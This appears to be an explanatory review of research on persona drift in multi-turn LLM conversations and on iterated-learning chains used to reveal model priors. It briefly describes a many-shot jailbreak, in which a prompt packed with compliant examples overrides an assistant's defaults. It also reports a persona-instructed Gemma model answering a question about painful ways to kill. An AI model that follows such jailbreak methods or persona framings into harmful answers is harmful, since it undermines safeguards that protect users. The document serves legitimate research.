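# Do multi-turn conversations pull model behavior back toward training priors?

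## What it means for a conversation to drift toward a prior

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that writes one side of a dialogue. People often begin by telling the assistant how to behave, such as to play a character, answer only in French, or help a pupil without giving the solution. In long conversations, assistants tend to follow such instructions less closely over time. Researchers call this change drift, and one explanation is that the model moves back toward the habits it learned in training.

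Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, recorded a case that looks just like this. They told Gemma 3, Google's open 27-billion-parameter model, to be the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and to stay in character even if someone asked whether it was an AI. When asked at the start of a conversation about the most painful way to kill someone, the model answered in Lestat's voice, with some admiring remarks on pressure points. After 102 rounds of interview questions about Lestat's life and tastes, the model refused under the same instruction. When asked at that point what kind of drug crack is, it replied "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant" and declined to say.

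### What the model reads at each turn

Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. For this Gemma model it is about 131,000, and the model's longest conversation in the experiment was 75,000, so the instruction to be Lestat was never cut off. The instruction was in the system prompt, text that the developer puts before the conversation and that most models learn in training to weigh more heavily than what users type. The turns, which are the alternating messages of user and model, come after the system prompt. A user's message and the reply to it make one round.

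The software around the model sends all of this afresh for every reply. Luz de Araujo and colleagues write the reply at round $t$ as

$$r_t = f_\theta(p, h_{t-1}, u_t)$$

where $p$ is the system prompt, $h_{t-1}$ is everything both sides have written so far and $u_t$ is the user's new message. The $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Training has two phases. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of books, websites and code. In post-training, the developer adjusts them further on dialogues, so that the replies become helpful, accurate and harmless by the developer's standards. Then the weights stay put. During a conversation neither $\theta$ nor $p$ changes, and only $h$ grows. The experimenters also ran Gemma at temperature 0, a setting that takes chance out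 of the choice of words. So the longer history is the only thing that can have turned the vampire into an assistant, and much of that history is the model's own answers to an interviewer who had greeted it as Lestat.

A model can stop speaking as its persona because the software has stopped sending it the persona's instructions. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated an always-on agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that had begun to talk about Paul as somebody else. According to a log of the requests, the first one included Paul's persona in a system prompt of 44,654 characters. When the software resumed the session, it left the persona out, and the system prompt shrank to 27,478 characters. It still sent all 21 messages of the conversation, which included the model's earlier replies as Paul.

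### Three things called the prior

The idea that drift should run toward trained habits comes from cognitive science, where a prior is what a learner expects before seeing the data. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) summarizes a 2007 proof by Griffiths and Kalish that a chain of idealized learners, each learning from data the previous one produced, converges to the prior they share. A model that keeps rereading its own output looks a little like such a chain. But we can't predict where the model will end up without knowing its prior, and "prior" has at least three meanings here.

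"Prior" can mean the distribution of pretraining text. A base model, which has only been pretrained, will continue whatever kind of text it is given, whether a forum quarrel or a sermon. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, compares a base model to an author who can write a vast cast of characters. "Prior" can also mean the default behavior that post-training instills, in which the model plays one of those characters, the helpful Assistant, unless asked for something else. Finally, it can mean what the model predicts from the current prompt, which differs from one conversation to the next.

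*The Persona Selection Model* connects the three in Bayesian terms. Let $h$ be a hypothesis about what the Assistant is like (kind, rude, secretly malicious), $D$ the post-training dialogues and $c$ the conversation so far. The essay's verbal account then comes to

$$P(h \mid D, c) \;\propto\; P(h)\, P(D \mid h)\, P(c \mid h)$$

Pretraining supplies the prior, $P(h)$. Multiplying it by $P(D \mid h)$ favors the hypotheses that fit the post-training dialogues and gives the default. Multiplying again by $P(c \mid h)$ gives the current expectation. This last factor can favor different hypotheses than the default does, and it can outweigh the other two. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks this way. Someone fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

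These meanings can imply opposite changes in behavior. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked models for their favorite programming language. In a fresh chat, a post-trained model tends to answer that it has no preferences, whereas pretraining text is full of programmers with strong ones. A pull toward the post-trained default would therefore preserve the disclaimer, while a pull toward pretraining text would weaken it. Deep into a real coding session of 1,242 turns, one model answered Python and praised its instant feedback loop. With meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure in place of the session, the model still disclaimed preferences. So the real session moved it away from the post-trained default. It is harder to tell whether the model moved toward pretraining text, because the third meaning could also explain its answer. After hours of shared debugging,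 the likely next speaker is an opinionated colleague.

That third meaning can't be tested, because wherever a model goes, one can say afterwards that the context made it likely. The pretraining distribution is a real candidate but hard to observe, since developers often don't release the base model. One can check for drift toward the post-trained default with a released model, so it makes sense to use the word "reversion" only for that drift.

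### A hypothesis that can fail

If conversations revert to a prior in this sense, those that start from different instructions should grow more alike over the turns, and they should end up where the same model ends up with no instruction. The second prediction is stronger because it implies the first. If a model told to play a vampire and the same model told to act as a Socratic tutor both come to behave like the uninstructed model, they also come to behave like each other. But they could become alike without reverting, for instance if both picked up the style of a talkative user.

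Both predictions concern change, so an experimenter has to measure the gap between personas at the start as well as at the end. Two characters that sound alike at round 100 may have sounded alike at round 1, because personas can become similar before any long conversation takes place. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes a "persona collapse" in which a model receives many different personas and the differences between them disappear.

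If conversations drift toward a prior, an instruction that asks for something close to the model's default should produce little drift, because the behavior starts near the prior.

 

The evidence on this is suggestive. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 played students with ADHD, and the students' symptoms drifted over 28 turns. The experimenters left out the default persona and the one with mild symptoms because those show negligible drift. Reversion to a prior could explain this difference, but so could the measuring scale, which counts symptoms upward from zero, so a persona that starts near the bottom has few symptoms to lose.

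### Four other reasons a conversation might drift

A behavior that has appeared once in a conversation tends to appear again. To measure this carryover, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, marked whether each answer in a conversation showed a behavior such as refusal. For refusals, they then added the probability that a refusal follows a refusal to the probability that a non-refusal follows a non-refusal. The sum is 1 if the previous answer makes no difference. It averaged 1.31 across their datasets and was nearly 1.6 for refusals. Part of this carryover may come from the questions, which the experimenters had sorted so that similar ones were next to each other.

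*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by setting conversations in which the user confides something personal and then returns to small matters against conversations that stay shallow throughout. In one conversation of the first kind, the user had mentioned a panic attack. Several turns later, when the user only needed to find a project rubric, the model still advised asking a trusted adult for help if the search set off another attack. The model in the shallow conversation just gave scheduling advice. The effect faded over the following turns. While it lasts, this carryover makes the model's behavior depend on what was said earlier, whereas a model reverting to its prior should end up behaving the same way regardless.

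Models also take on the manner of whoever they are talking to. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) documents that models adapt their language to earlier turns, and that how they adapt depends on which speaker's part they take over. In *PRISM-X* (2026), sycophancy in users and models reinforced itself from turn to turn when the users were human, but not when they were simulated. Many drift experiments use simulated or scripted users, so they may understate this effect. It is also easy to mistake for reversion to a prior, because people usually write to a model as they would to an assistant, and a model that adapts to them will sound like an assistant.

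Changing a model's conversation partner can separate the model's own tendencies from the partner's influence. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns, first against copies of themselves and then against other models. In the mixed pairs, models moved away from where they had ended up with their own copies and toward where their partner had ended up with its copies. Some models moved much more than others.

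Errors may also accumulate. If a model breaks a constraint in round 10, the mistake is part of its input in round 11, which may make it more likely to repeat the mistake. If so, the deviation should keep growing, but not toward any particular behavior. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tracked the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between several models' predictions and those of GPT-4.1. They found that the divergence leveled off and that it tended to shrink after turns in which it was large. They interpreted this shrinking as a restoring force.

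That counts against runaway error, at least over conversations of about ten turns, but it is only weak evidence for a pull toward the default, because noisy measurements around a constant level also tend to fall after a high value. The reference was GPT-4.1 with the user's goal in its prompt, so a model could settle at a steady distance from that reference without moving closer to its own default.

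Finally, there may be no pull at all. Sampling makes each reply slightly random, and these small differences would add up, so conversations with the same beginning would spread further and further apart. Ko and Geiping's debates did not spread this way. When a model debated a copy of itself, the final replies fell within a bounded region characteristic of that model, and runs with different random seeds returned to comparable regions.

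### Why the baseline has to be as long as the conversation

A falling compliance score is consistent with reversion to a prior, but also with most of the other explanations. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) reports that, under pressure from the user, Gemini Flash-Lite fell short of a stated constraint in 42% of runs at turn 1, 79% at turn 2 and 87% at turn 5, although it could still recall the constraint each time. There was no such jump with neutral prompts, so the pressure evidently mattered. The scores don't show whether the offending answers resembled what Flash-Lite writes without a constraint.

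The same gap appears in data from care assistants for older adults. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), 455 of 4,338 assistant turns departed from the assigned role. In sessions on physical wellness, the share rose from 3% at the start to 38% about two thirds of the way through. The labels classify these departures as lapses of function, boundary or process, but not by what the assistant was moving toward.

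To find the direction of drift, we have to run the same model without the instruction, on comparable user messages and for the same number of rounds. The number of rounds has to match because length alone can change behavior. Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran this baseline by leaving $p$ empty. In their conversations about practical tasks, the general quality of answers fell in the late rounds both with and without a persona. If they had used a fresh model as the baseline, the persona would have seemed to cause that decline.

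Models can also move away from their default character during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the default Assistant from other characters, and tracked models' positions along it in conversations of up to 15 turns with no system prompt. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI.

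Researchers therefore need to measure the uninstructed model at both the start and the end of the conversation. Suppose the model with a persona and the uninstructed baseline behave the same way by the end. If the baseline also behaved that way at the start, the instruction has faded and the default behavior has returned. If the baseline has changed too, the instruction has still faded, but the topic or the user may have led both models to behavior that differs from how either one started.

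A smooth conversation doesn't prove that the persona has survived, either. Fraile Navarro tested ten agents whose software had dropped the Paul persona and greeted them without using the name. All ten chatted normally, but when asked directly who they were, they all identified themselves as Claude.

Even the vampire example needs to be compared with what Gemma says at round 102 without a persona. The refusal sounds like the default because it is in an assistant's voice. But after 102 rounds of practical requests instead of interview questions, the same model, still instructed to be Lestat, explained what crack is and how it works, also in an assistant's plain prose. Neither answer sounds like Lestat, and without the comparison we can't tell which is closer to the default.

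## Why a chain of learners ends at its prior

In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett published experiments that resemble the children's game of telephone. One person studied a story or a picture and then reproduced it from memory. The next person saw only that reproduction and made another from memory, and so on. Psychologists call this serial reproduction. Xu and Griffiths (2010) describe two of Bartlett's results in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*. An Egyptian hieroglyph that looked like an owl turned into a cat. English speakers passing on a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", replaced many of its supernatural details with things familiar from English culture.

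Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a memory partly from what their culture has taught them to expect, and that repetition exaggerates the effect. His conclusion was plausible but hard to check, because nobody had measured beforehand what the participants expected. The main evidence that they were inclined toward cats was the same drawing of a cat that the inclination was supposed to explain. Testing the idea properly requires a theory of where a chain should end and a way to measure people's expectations without running the chain.

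### How each learner infers and passes on

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) supplied the theory for iterated learning, which is closely related to serial reproduction. In iterated learning, each participant infers a general rule from examples and then produces new examples for the next participant. Linguists use it to model how languages change, since everyone learns a language from people who also had to learn it.

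Call the examples $d$, for data, and a possible rule $h$, for hypothesis. In the case of language, $d$ is a set of utterances and $h$ is a language that could have produced them. Griffiths and Kalish assume that learners weigh the hypotheses by Bayes' rule:

$$p(h \mid d) = \frac{p(d \mid h)\,p(h)}{p(d)}$$

Here $p(h)$ is the prior probability of each hypothesis, and the likelihood, $p(d \mid h)$, is the probability of getting these data if the hypothesis is true. The denominator, $p(d)$, is the average probability of the data across all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities, $p(h \mid d)$, add up to 1.

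Griffiths and Kalish prefer to think of a prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. Anything that makes some hypotheses easier to reach than others contributes to it, including past experience and a limited working memory. A prior in this sense doesn't have to be innate or a conscious belief.

The learner still has to choose a hypothesis. In the main version of the theory, learners sample from the posterior, so someone who gives a language a 70% probability adopts it 70% of the time. Psychologists have often found that people's choices match probabilities in this way. The learner then produces new data from the chosen hypothesis, and the next learner starts from the same prior.

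### A chain of coin flippers

Suppose each learner has to work out a coin's bias, meaning its chance of landing heads. All of them start with the prior Beta(5,5), a bell-shaped distribution between 0 and 1 with its peak at 0.5. They expect a roughly fair coin but are open to persuasion. A learner who sees $k$ heads in $n$ flips has the posterior Beta$(5+k,\ 5+n-k)$, whose mean is

$$\frac{5+k}{10+n}$$

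The prior therefore has the same effect on the average as ten imaginary flips, five of them heads. The learner draws a bias from the posterior, flips a coin with that bias $n$ times and passes on only the results.

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and each learner sees 10 flips, the first learner sees 9 heads on average and arrives at an expected bias of $(5+9)/20 = 0.7$. A coin with that bias gives the second learner 7 heads on average, for an expected bias of 0.6. The third learner's is 0.55. Each learner uses the evidence but gives the ten real flips the same weight as the ten imaginary flips in its prior, which halves the remaining distance to 0.5 each time.

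If each learner sees 90 flips, the data outweigh the prior nine to one. The expected bias then goes from 0.9 to 0.86 and then to 0.824. In general, the expected bias after $t$ learners is

$$0.5 + 0.4\left(\frac{n}{n+10}\right)^{t}$$

With 10 flips, the expected bias reaches 0.55 after three learners, and with 90 flips it takes twenty. The expected bias still converges to 0.5 however large $n$ is, because the fraction in brackets is always less than 1.

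These are averages over many chains. A single chain doesn't settle at 0.5, because the flips and the choice of hypothesis are both random. Even after hundreds of learners, the bias keeps moving, and it lies between 0.35 and 0.65 about two thirds of the time, just as it would if it were drawn from Beta(5,5). But the probability of finding the chain at each value does settle. These probabilities form the chain's stationary distribution, which here is the prior.

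### The proof

This holds for any prior and any kind of data. Because each learner's hypothesis depends on earlier ones only through the hypothesis just before it, the sequence is what mathematicians call a Markov chain. To show that the prior is its stationary distribution, suppose that one learner's hypothesis $h$ already has the probabilities given by the prior. Then work out the probability that the next learner adopts some hypothesis $h'$, by adding up every route from $h$ through the data to $h'$:

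$$\sum_{d} p(h' \mid d) \sum_{h} p(d \mid h)\,p(h) = \sum_{d} p(h' \mid d)\,p(d) = \sum_{d} p(d \mid h')\,p(h') = p(h')$$

The inner sum on the left is the definition of $p(d)$, which gives the second expression. Bayes' rule turns $p(h' \mid d)\,p(d)$ into $p(d \mid h')\,p(h')$. The probabilities of all the data $h'$ could produce add up to 1, which leaves $p(h')$. The next learner's hypothesis therefore also follows the prior distribution, and so does every later learner's.

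So a chain that has reached the prior stays there. It reaches the prior from any starting point only if learners can also move, in one step or several, from any hypothesis to any other, without being locked into a fixed cycle. Griffiths and Kalish give an example where this fails, with two languages whose speakers call out "Gavagai!" at some objects and stay silent at others. If the languages disagree about every object and speakers never make a mistake, a single observation identifies the language with certainty. Whichever language comes first then lasts forever, whatever the prior. If the languages overlap at all, or speakers sometimes make mistakes, the chain can move from one language to the other. The coin flippers can always move between hypotheses, since any bias strictly between 0 and 1 can produce any run of flips.

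Statisticians had been using the same procedure for decades under the name of Gibbs sampling. It draws random samples from a distribution over several quantities when drawing them all at once is too hard. You pick arbitrary starting values, redraw one quantity given the current values of the others, then redraw the next, and keep cycling through them. After enough rounds, the values behave like samples from the full distribution, regardless of where they started. A chain of learners does this with two quantities, alternately drawing a hypothesis given the data and data given the hypothesis. The full distribution here is $p(d \mid h)\,p(h)$, so the hypotheses on their own end up distributed according to the prior.

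Results about Gibbs sampling therefore apply here too. The distance from the stationary distribution shrinks geometrically, as it did for the coin. The distribution of the data also converges, to the mixture produced by repeatedly drawing a hypothesis from the prior and generating data from it. This is useful because an experimenter usually sees only the data learners produce. This convergence also holds for learners who average their predictions over all hypotheses instead of choosing one, which may better describe a system that just predicts what comes next.

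Griffiths and Kalish checked the theorem on simulated chains with 260 miniature languages. In four of them, the parts of an utterance corresponded to the parts of its meaning, and the other 256 could pair utterances with meanings in any way. The four structured languages appeared often when the prior gave them half the total probability and rarely when it gave them 1%. Giving each learner more utterances didn't change these frequencies, but each language tended to last longer before the chain moved to another. Someone who saw only a short stretch of such a chain could easily conclude that it preserves whatever it starts with. A failure to drift over a few steps is therefore weak evidence against the theory unless we know how much information each step carries.

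### Learners who choose the most probable hypothesis

This result depends on learners sampling from the posterior. A learner has the best chance of matching the previous speaker's language by always choosing the one with the highest posterior probability. Chains of learners who do this also favor the languages that the prior favors, but more strongly than the prior does.

The two "Gavagai!" languages show why. Suppose they agree on half of all objects, speakers make a mistake 5% of the time, and the prior gives language 1 a probability of 60%. Each learner observes a speaker's response to one object. If the languages agree on that object, the response doesn't distinguish them, so learners who sample adopt language 1 with probability 60%, while learners who maximize always adopt it. If the languages differ, maximizers adopt whichever one fits the response. Among maximizers, language 1 therefore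 passes from speaker to learner 97.5% of the time, and language 2 only 47.5% of the time. In the long run, maximizers speak language 1 about 95% of the time.

They would end up at the same 95% whether the prior for language 1 was 51% or 94%. An observer of such a chain could therefore learn which language the learners prefer, but not how strongly.

The effect can be much larger with more hypotheses. *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language* (Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, 2006) modeled languages that assign each of four meanings to one of four classes, such as types of verb ending. A language is fully regular if all four meanings share a class and fully irregular if each has a different one. The prior favored regularity only slightly, making each fully regular language 1.7 times as probable as each fully irregular one. After iterated learning by maximizers who each saw ten examples,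 that ratio exceeded 4,000. The four fully regular languages together had 2% of the prior probability and 58% of the final probability. With only three examples per learner, they ended with 84%.

The amount of data therefore affects where these chains end. This explains why earlier computer simulations of language change had found that regular languages emerge when learners see few examples, even though the theorem for samplers implied that the number of examples shouldn't matter. Many of the simulated learners had in effect been maximizing. The model of Dowman and colleagues also reproduced a pattern in real languages, where irregular forms survive best in common words. In English, the ten most common verbs all have irregular past tenses. Learners hear them often enough for the data to override the preference for regularity.

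If the coin-flip learners instead always choose the most probable bias after seeing 10 flips, their chains still center on 0.5, but the standard deviation falls from 0.15 to 0.10. With 90 flips it is 0.12, closer to the prior's 0.15.

For language models, this choice corresponds roughly to the temperature setting. At temperature 1, a model draws each word with the probability it assigns to that word. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used this setting for GPT-4 because the theorem requires sampling. At temperature 0, the setting for Gemma in the vampire conversations, a model always takes the most probable word. This is similar to choosing the most probable hypothesis, though not quite the same, so a chain run this way could make a mild preference look like a strong one.

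### Chains of people

Kalish and Griffiths, with another psychologist, tested the theorem on 288 undergraduates. They avoided Bartlett's difficulty by choosing a task for which earlier experiments had measured what people expect. On each trial, a student saw a horizontal bar, set the height of a vertical bar, and then saw the correct height. After 50 trials, the student did another 50 without seeing the correct answers. Those 50 responses became the correct answers for the next student, who didn't know where they had come from. In the earlier experiments, people tended to begin by assuming that the vertical bar's height increases linearly with the horizontal bar's length, and they learned that relationship fastest.

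The students formed 32 chains of nine. The first student learned a rising straight line in a quarter of the chains, and a falling line, a U-shaped curve or a random scatter of points in the others. Within a few generations, 28 chains had arrived at the rising line. Three ended on a falling line, and one hadn't settled by the ninth student.

The 28 are strong evidence, because most of them had started from something else and the experimenters had predicted where they would end. The exceptions are harder to interpret. People's prior may also give some weight to falling lines, in which case a few chains should be on one at any time. But two of the three had started from a falling line and could just have been slow to leave it. The third started from random points, which suggests that falling lines have some weight in the prior. Nine students per chain are too few to map the whole distribution.

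Xu and Griffiths returned to Bartlett's own subject, memory. In their account, someone who has glimpsed an object has a noisy impression of it and also knows what such objects are usually like. The best guess combines the two. If the impression is $x$ and the average object of that kind measures $\mu_0$, then the best guess is

$$\lambda x + (1-\lambda)\mu_0, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_x^2/\sigma_0^2}$$

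where $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance among the objects. The coin flippers' rule has the same form, with $\lambda = n/(n+10)$. Noisier impressions make $\lambda$ smaller and speed up the drift toward $\mu_0$, and vaguer expectations slow it down.

On this view, a memory bias toward the typical is useful because it makes reconstructions more accurate on average. But in a chain, each person treats the previous person's guess as a fresh observation and applies the prior again, even though the guess already includes it.

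To test this, Xu and Griffiths used pictures of fish that differed only in width. They trained one group of students on farmed fish that averaged 3.66 cm and another on farmed fish that averaged 4.72 cm. Each student then saw a fish for half a second and adjusted a second fish to match it from memory. The next student in the group saw the adjusted versions. The first students in both groups saw the same even spread of widths, and their reproductions averaged 4.2 cm in each group. By the eighteenth student, the average was 3.20 cm in the first group and 3.68 cm in the second.

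The two groups differed in the predicted direction, but both ended with fish much narrower than those they were trained on. Xu and Griffiths suspected that people come to the experiment already expecting narrower fish, so they ran the task without any training. Those chains ended at an average width of 3.54 cm. Almost all the chains that started with very narrow fish moved toward wider ones, so the students weren't just shrinking every fish. Xu and Griffiths concluded that the trained students had compromised between their training and their everyday expectations.

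A compromise could explain the result for the group trained on wide fish, since 3.68 is between 3.54 and 4.72, but not for the other group, since 3.20 is below both 3.54 and 3.66. A small, constant error in making the adjustments could account for the rest. In these chains, each reproduction kept about 66% of a fish's distance from the resting point, so an error of 0.1 cm at every step would eventually shift the resting point by about 0.3 cm. A chain accumulates any consistent bias, whether it comes from what people expect or from how they respond, and we can't tell which from the endpoint alone.

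In another experiment, each student was later shown their own reproductions, mixed in with other fish so that they wouldn't notice. This is closer to a model rereading its own output. Each student had three chains, starting from a narrow, a medium and a wide fish, and the chains usually met after about 20 reproductions. The analysis left out students whose chains never met, so it doesn't show how reliably people converge. But the two training groups again ended at different widths, 3.32 cm and 4.01 cm, and the exclusion doesn't explain that difference.

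A final experiment tested whether chains drift to an overall average. Students learned about two species of fish, one narrow and one wide, that differed in color. When the colors were visible during the memory task, a distribution with two peaks fitted the reproductions of 34 out of 35 students better than one with a single peak. When every fish was gray, this was true of 18 out of 34. So chains can preserve a prior with two peaks, but they do so much more reliably when every step includes a cue to which peak applies.

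### What the theorem assumes

All the learners must have the same prior. If they don't, the chain may not end at the average of their priors, because learners with firm expectations have more influence than those who are easily persuaded. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* summarizes this finding, by Navarro and colleagues, as "extremists win". Suppose our coin flippers, still seeing 10 flips each, take turns with learners who hold the prior Beta(90,10) and so firmly expect a bias of 0.9. The firm learners end up averaging 0.88, while the others go from 0.5 to 0.69. Separate calls to a single language model with the same prompt share a prior, which makes such a model convenient for these experiments. Researchers have run chains on GPT-4 and on the older model BERT, the latter in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022).

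Learners must also have the correct likelihood, meaning they must know how the previous learner's hypothesis produced the data. Suppose one tail in ten is recorded as a head and the learners don't know it. The average bias then ends at 0.55 instead of 0.5 with 10 flips per learner, and at 0.74 with 90 flips, because learners who see more data give more weight to the faulty records. Under the theorem's assumptions, more data only slow the chain's approach to the prior, but when the likelihood is wrong, more data can make the chain end further from it.

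For a chain to end at its prior, the learners must sample their hypotheses, for the reasons the maximizing learners illustrate, and the chain must be able to get from any hypothesis to any other.

A chain of learners ends at its prior only if nothing enters the chain from outside. In the coin example, each learner sees only what the previous one produced. If each learner also saw a few flips of the original coin, every step would add new evidence about that coin, and the end of the chain would still depend on it. In a conversation with a model, the user's new messages also bring in information from outside.

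Finally, learners must not remember anything from before the previous step. Experiments with a new person at each step guarantee this by design. The students who reproduced their own fish could have remembered earlier ones, so Xu and Griffiths checked whether each reproduction depended on the fish from two steps back after controlling for the latest one. It hardly did, with average partial correlations of 0.07 and 0.11 in the two groups. Those students had seen each fish for half a second, among many others, and didn't know that any of them were their own. By contrast, a chat model's context usually includes every earlier reply and the instruction it started from.

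## Do language models in a chain reveal their priors?

An experimenter running a transmission chain on a chat model has to keep earlier replies out of the model's context. Zhu and Griffiths did this with GPT-4. In each prompt, they gave the model one piece of data and asked for one number, without referring to earlier rounds.

### How long GPT-4 expects men to live

In one task, a system prompt tells GPT-4 that it is an expert at predicting future events. The user's message gives a man's current age and asks what age he might reach. Suppose he is 40 and GPT-4 answers 80. Software then picks a random age between 1 and 80, say 23, and the next prompt asks about a 23-year-old man. GPT-4's new answer becomes the upper limit for the next random age, and so on.

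Here the lifespan is the hypothesis and the current age is the data. The random age represents a chance meeting. If a man will live to 80, you are equally likely to meet him at any age up to 80. GPT-4 does only half of each step, going from the data to a hypothesis. The software then generates new data from that hypothesis, using a likelihood that Zhu and Griffiths chose. If GPT-4 assumes the same likelihood and samples its answers from the posterior, its predictions should eventually follow its prior for men's lifespans.

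Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 iterations for each task. By their estimate, the lifespan chains converged after 2 iterations, cake baking times after 3, film running times after 5, the reigns of pharaohs after 8, the lengths of poems after 10 and box-office takings after 11. This order makes sense because the predicted lifespan is much the same for a man of 20 as for a man of 50, so the starting age soon stops affecting the chain. A film that has already taken \$500 million must end with a much larger total than one that has taken \$5 million, so a high starting value affects the chain for longer.

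The most common answers in GPT-4's chains seemed to match those from earlier chains of people, though Zhu and Griffiths compared them only by eye, using published graphs. The distributions differed most for the lengths of pharaohs' reigns, which people tend to overestimate and GPT-4 estimated more accurately. But the resemblance to people doesn't show that the chains recovered GPT-4's own prior. If they did, that prior should help predict GPT-4's answers when there is no chain.

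They ran this check on causal judgments. GPT-4 read how many DNA fragments had an active gene, with and without exposure to a protein, and estimated the strength of background causes ($w_0$) and of the protein ($w_1$), each between 0 and 1. If the protein can only activate the gene, the probability that the gene is active in an exposed fragment is $1-(1-w_0)(1-w_1)$. The chains always used 16 fragments per group and converged after 7 iterations when the protein activated the gene and 8 when it suppressed the gene.

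Zhu and Griffiths then collected new judgments from GPT-4 with groups of 8, 16 or 32 fragments and tried to predict them with three Bayesian models that differed only in their priors. The first used the prior from the chains, the second used a uniform prior, and the third used a "sparse and strong" prior, which favors a few powerful causes and comes from research on human reasoning. The table gives each model's correlation with GPT-4's judgments (Pearson's *r*) and its root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), a measure of the typical error.

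| | Uniform prior | Sparse and strong prior | Prior from the chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein activates gene, *r* | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Protein activates gene, RMSD | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Protein suppresses gene, *r* | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Protein suppresses gene, RMSD | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The prior from the chains did best on three of the four measures, so the chains probably picked up something about how GPT-4 judges causes. But its advantage over a uniform prior was small, and the uniform prior did slightly better on the fourth measure. With groups of 8 to 32 fragments, the choice of prior may make little difference.

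### How a coin chain can produce a false prior

In another task, the prompt gave GPT-4 the number of heads in 10 coin flips, and GPT-4 predicted the number in 100 flips. The next prompt used the result of 10 simulated flips of a coin with the predicted bias. By the twelfth iteration, most predictions were close to all heads or all tails. If these predictions reflect GPT-4's prior, that prior puts nearly all its probability on completely biased coins. Chains of people had produced similar results, which Zhu and Griffiths took as support for their method.

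Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found it odd that a model would expect such coins and proposed that it may just repeat the observed proportion, so that 7 heads in 10 flips becomes 70 in 100. That proportion is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the bias that makes the observed flips most probable, and it involves no prior.

Let $\omega_t$ be the number of heads among the $N$ flips at step $t$. If the model repeats the previous proportion, then

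$$\omega_t \sim \text{Binomial}\!\left(N,\ \frac{\omega_{t-1}}{N}\right)$$

Once all $N$ flips land heads, the model predicts only heads, the software produces only heads, and the chain stays at all heads forever. The same happens with tails. From any other count, the chain always has some chance of reaching all heads or all tails, so every chain eventually gets stuck at one of them.

The average tells us how often it is heads. A binomial count with $N$ flips and probability $\omega_{t-1}/N$ has the mean $\omega_{t-1}$, so the expected number of heads never changes from its starting value, $\omega_0$. In the end the count is $N$ with some probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, which makes its average $qN$. Therefore

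$$q = \frac{\omega_0}{N}$$

A chain that starts with 7 heads in 10 flips has a 0.7 probability of ending at all heads, regardless of the model's prior about coins. Cui and Yu call this kind of result a "false prior".

Twelve iterations produce most of the effect. The average of $\theta(1-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the proportion of heads, is multiplied by $1-1/N$ at each iteration, where $N$ is the number of flips. This average is zero only when $\theta$ is always 0 or 1. With 10 flips, it falls to 28% of its starting value after 12 iterations.

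This could also explain why Zhu and Griffiths estimated that the coin chains had converged after a single iteration, yet describe the predictions as moving gradually toward the extremes. For the causal chains, they judged convergence with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another. If they used it for the coins too, it would not have detected the change, because the coins' starting biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 were symmetrical and the predictions would have spread equally in both directions.

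### Starting the chains from different places

If a model samples from a posterior, its chains should end with the same distribution from any reasonable start. Cui and Yu tested this by running the coin task on six models at temperature 1, with starts ranging from 0 to 10 heads, and comparing where the chains ended.

GPT-4o mini behaved like a model that repeats the proportion. Its chains ended at all heads or all tails, and the share that ended at all heads rose linearly with the starting count, as the formula predicts. The starting count made no difference for Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose predictions formed a bell shape around 0.5. It also made no difference for Llama 3.1 70B, but most of that model's predictions were toward the all-tails end.

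GPT-4o's chains consistently ended at all heads. Cui and Yu traced this to the model's tendency not to predict 0 heads. Without such predictions, a chain could leave all tails but could not leave all heads, so every chain eventually ended at all heads. Gemma 2 2B instead tended not to predict all heads. How a model answers one rare prompt can therefore determine where the whole chain ends.

Passing the test isn't enough to show that a chain reveals a model's prior. GPT-4o's end point didn't depend on its starting point, but Cui and Yu don't conclude that it expects every coin to land heads. Coin flippers who always choose the most probable bias would also pass, even though their chains end up less spread out than their prior.

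Failing to converge isn't quite conclusive either. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites a Beta(0.03, 0.03) prior estimated from human experiments, which puts nearly all its weight close to 0 and 1. Perfect Bayesian samplers with this prior would be very slow to leave the extremes. If they started from 7 heads in 10, their average would still be 69% heads after 12 steps and would need more than a hundred steps to get halfway back to 50%. In a short chain, they would look a lot like a model that repeats the proportion.

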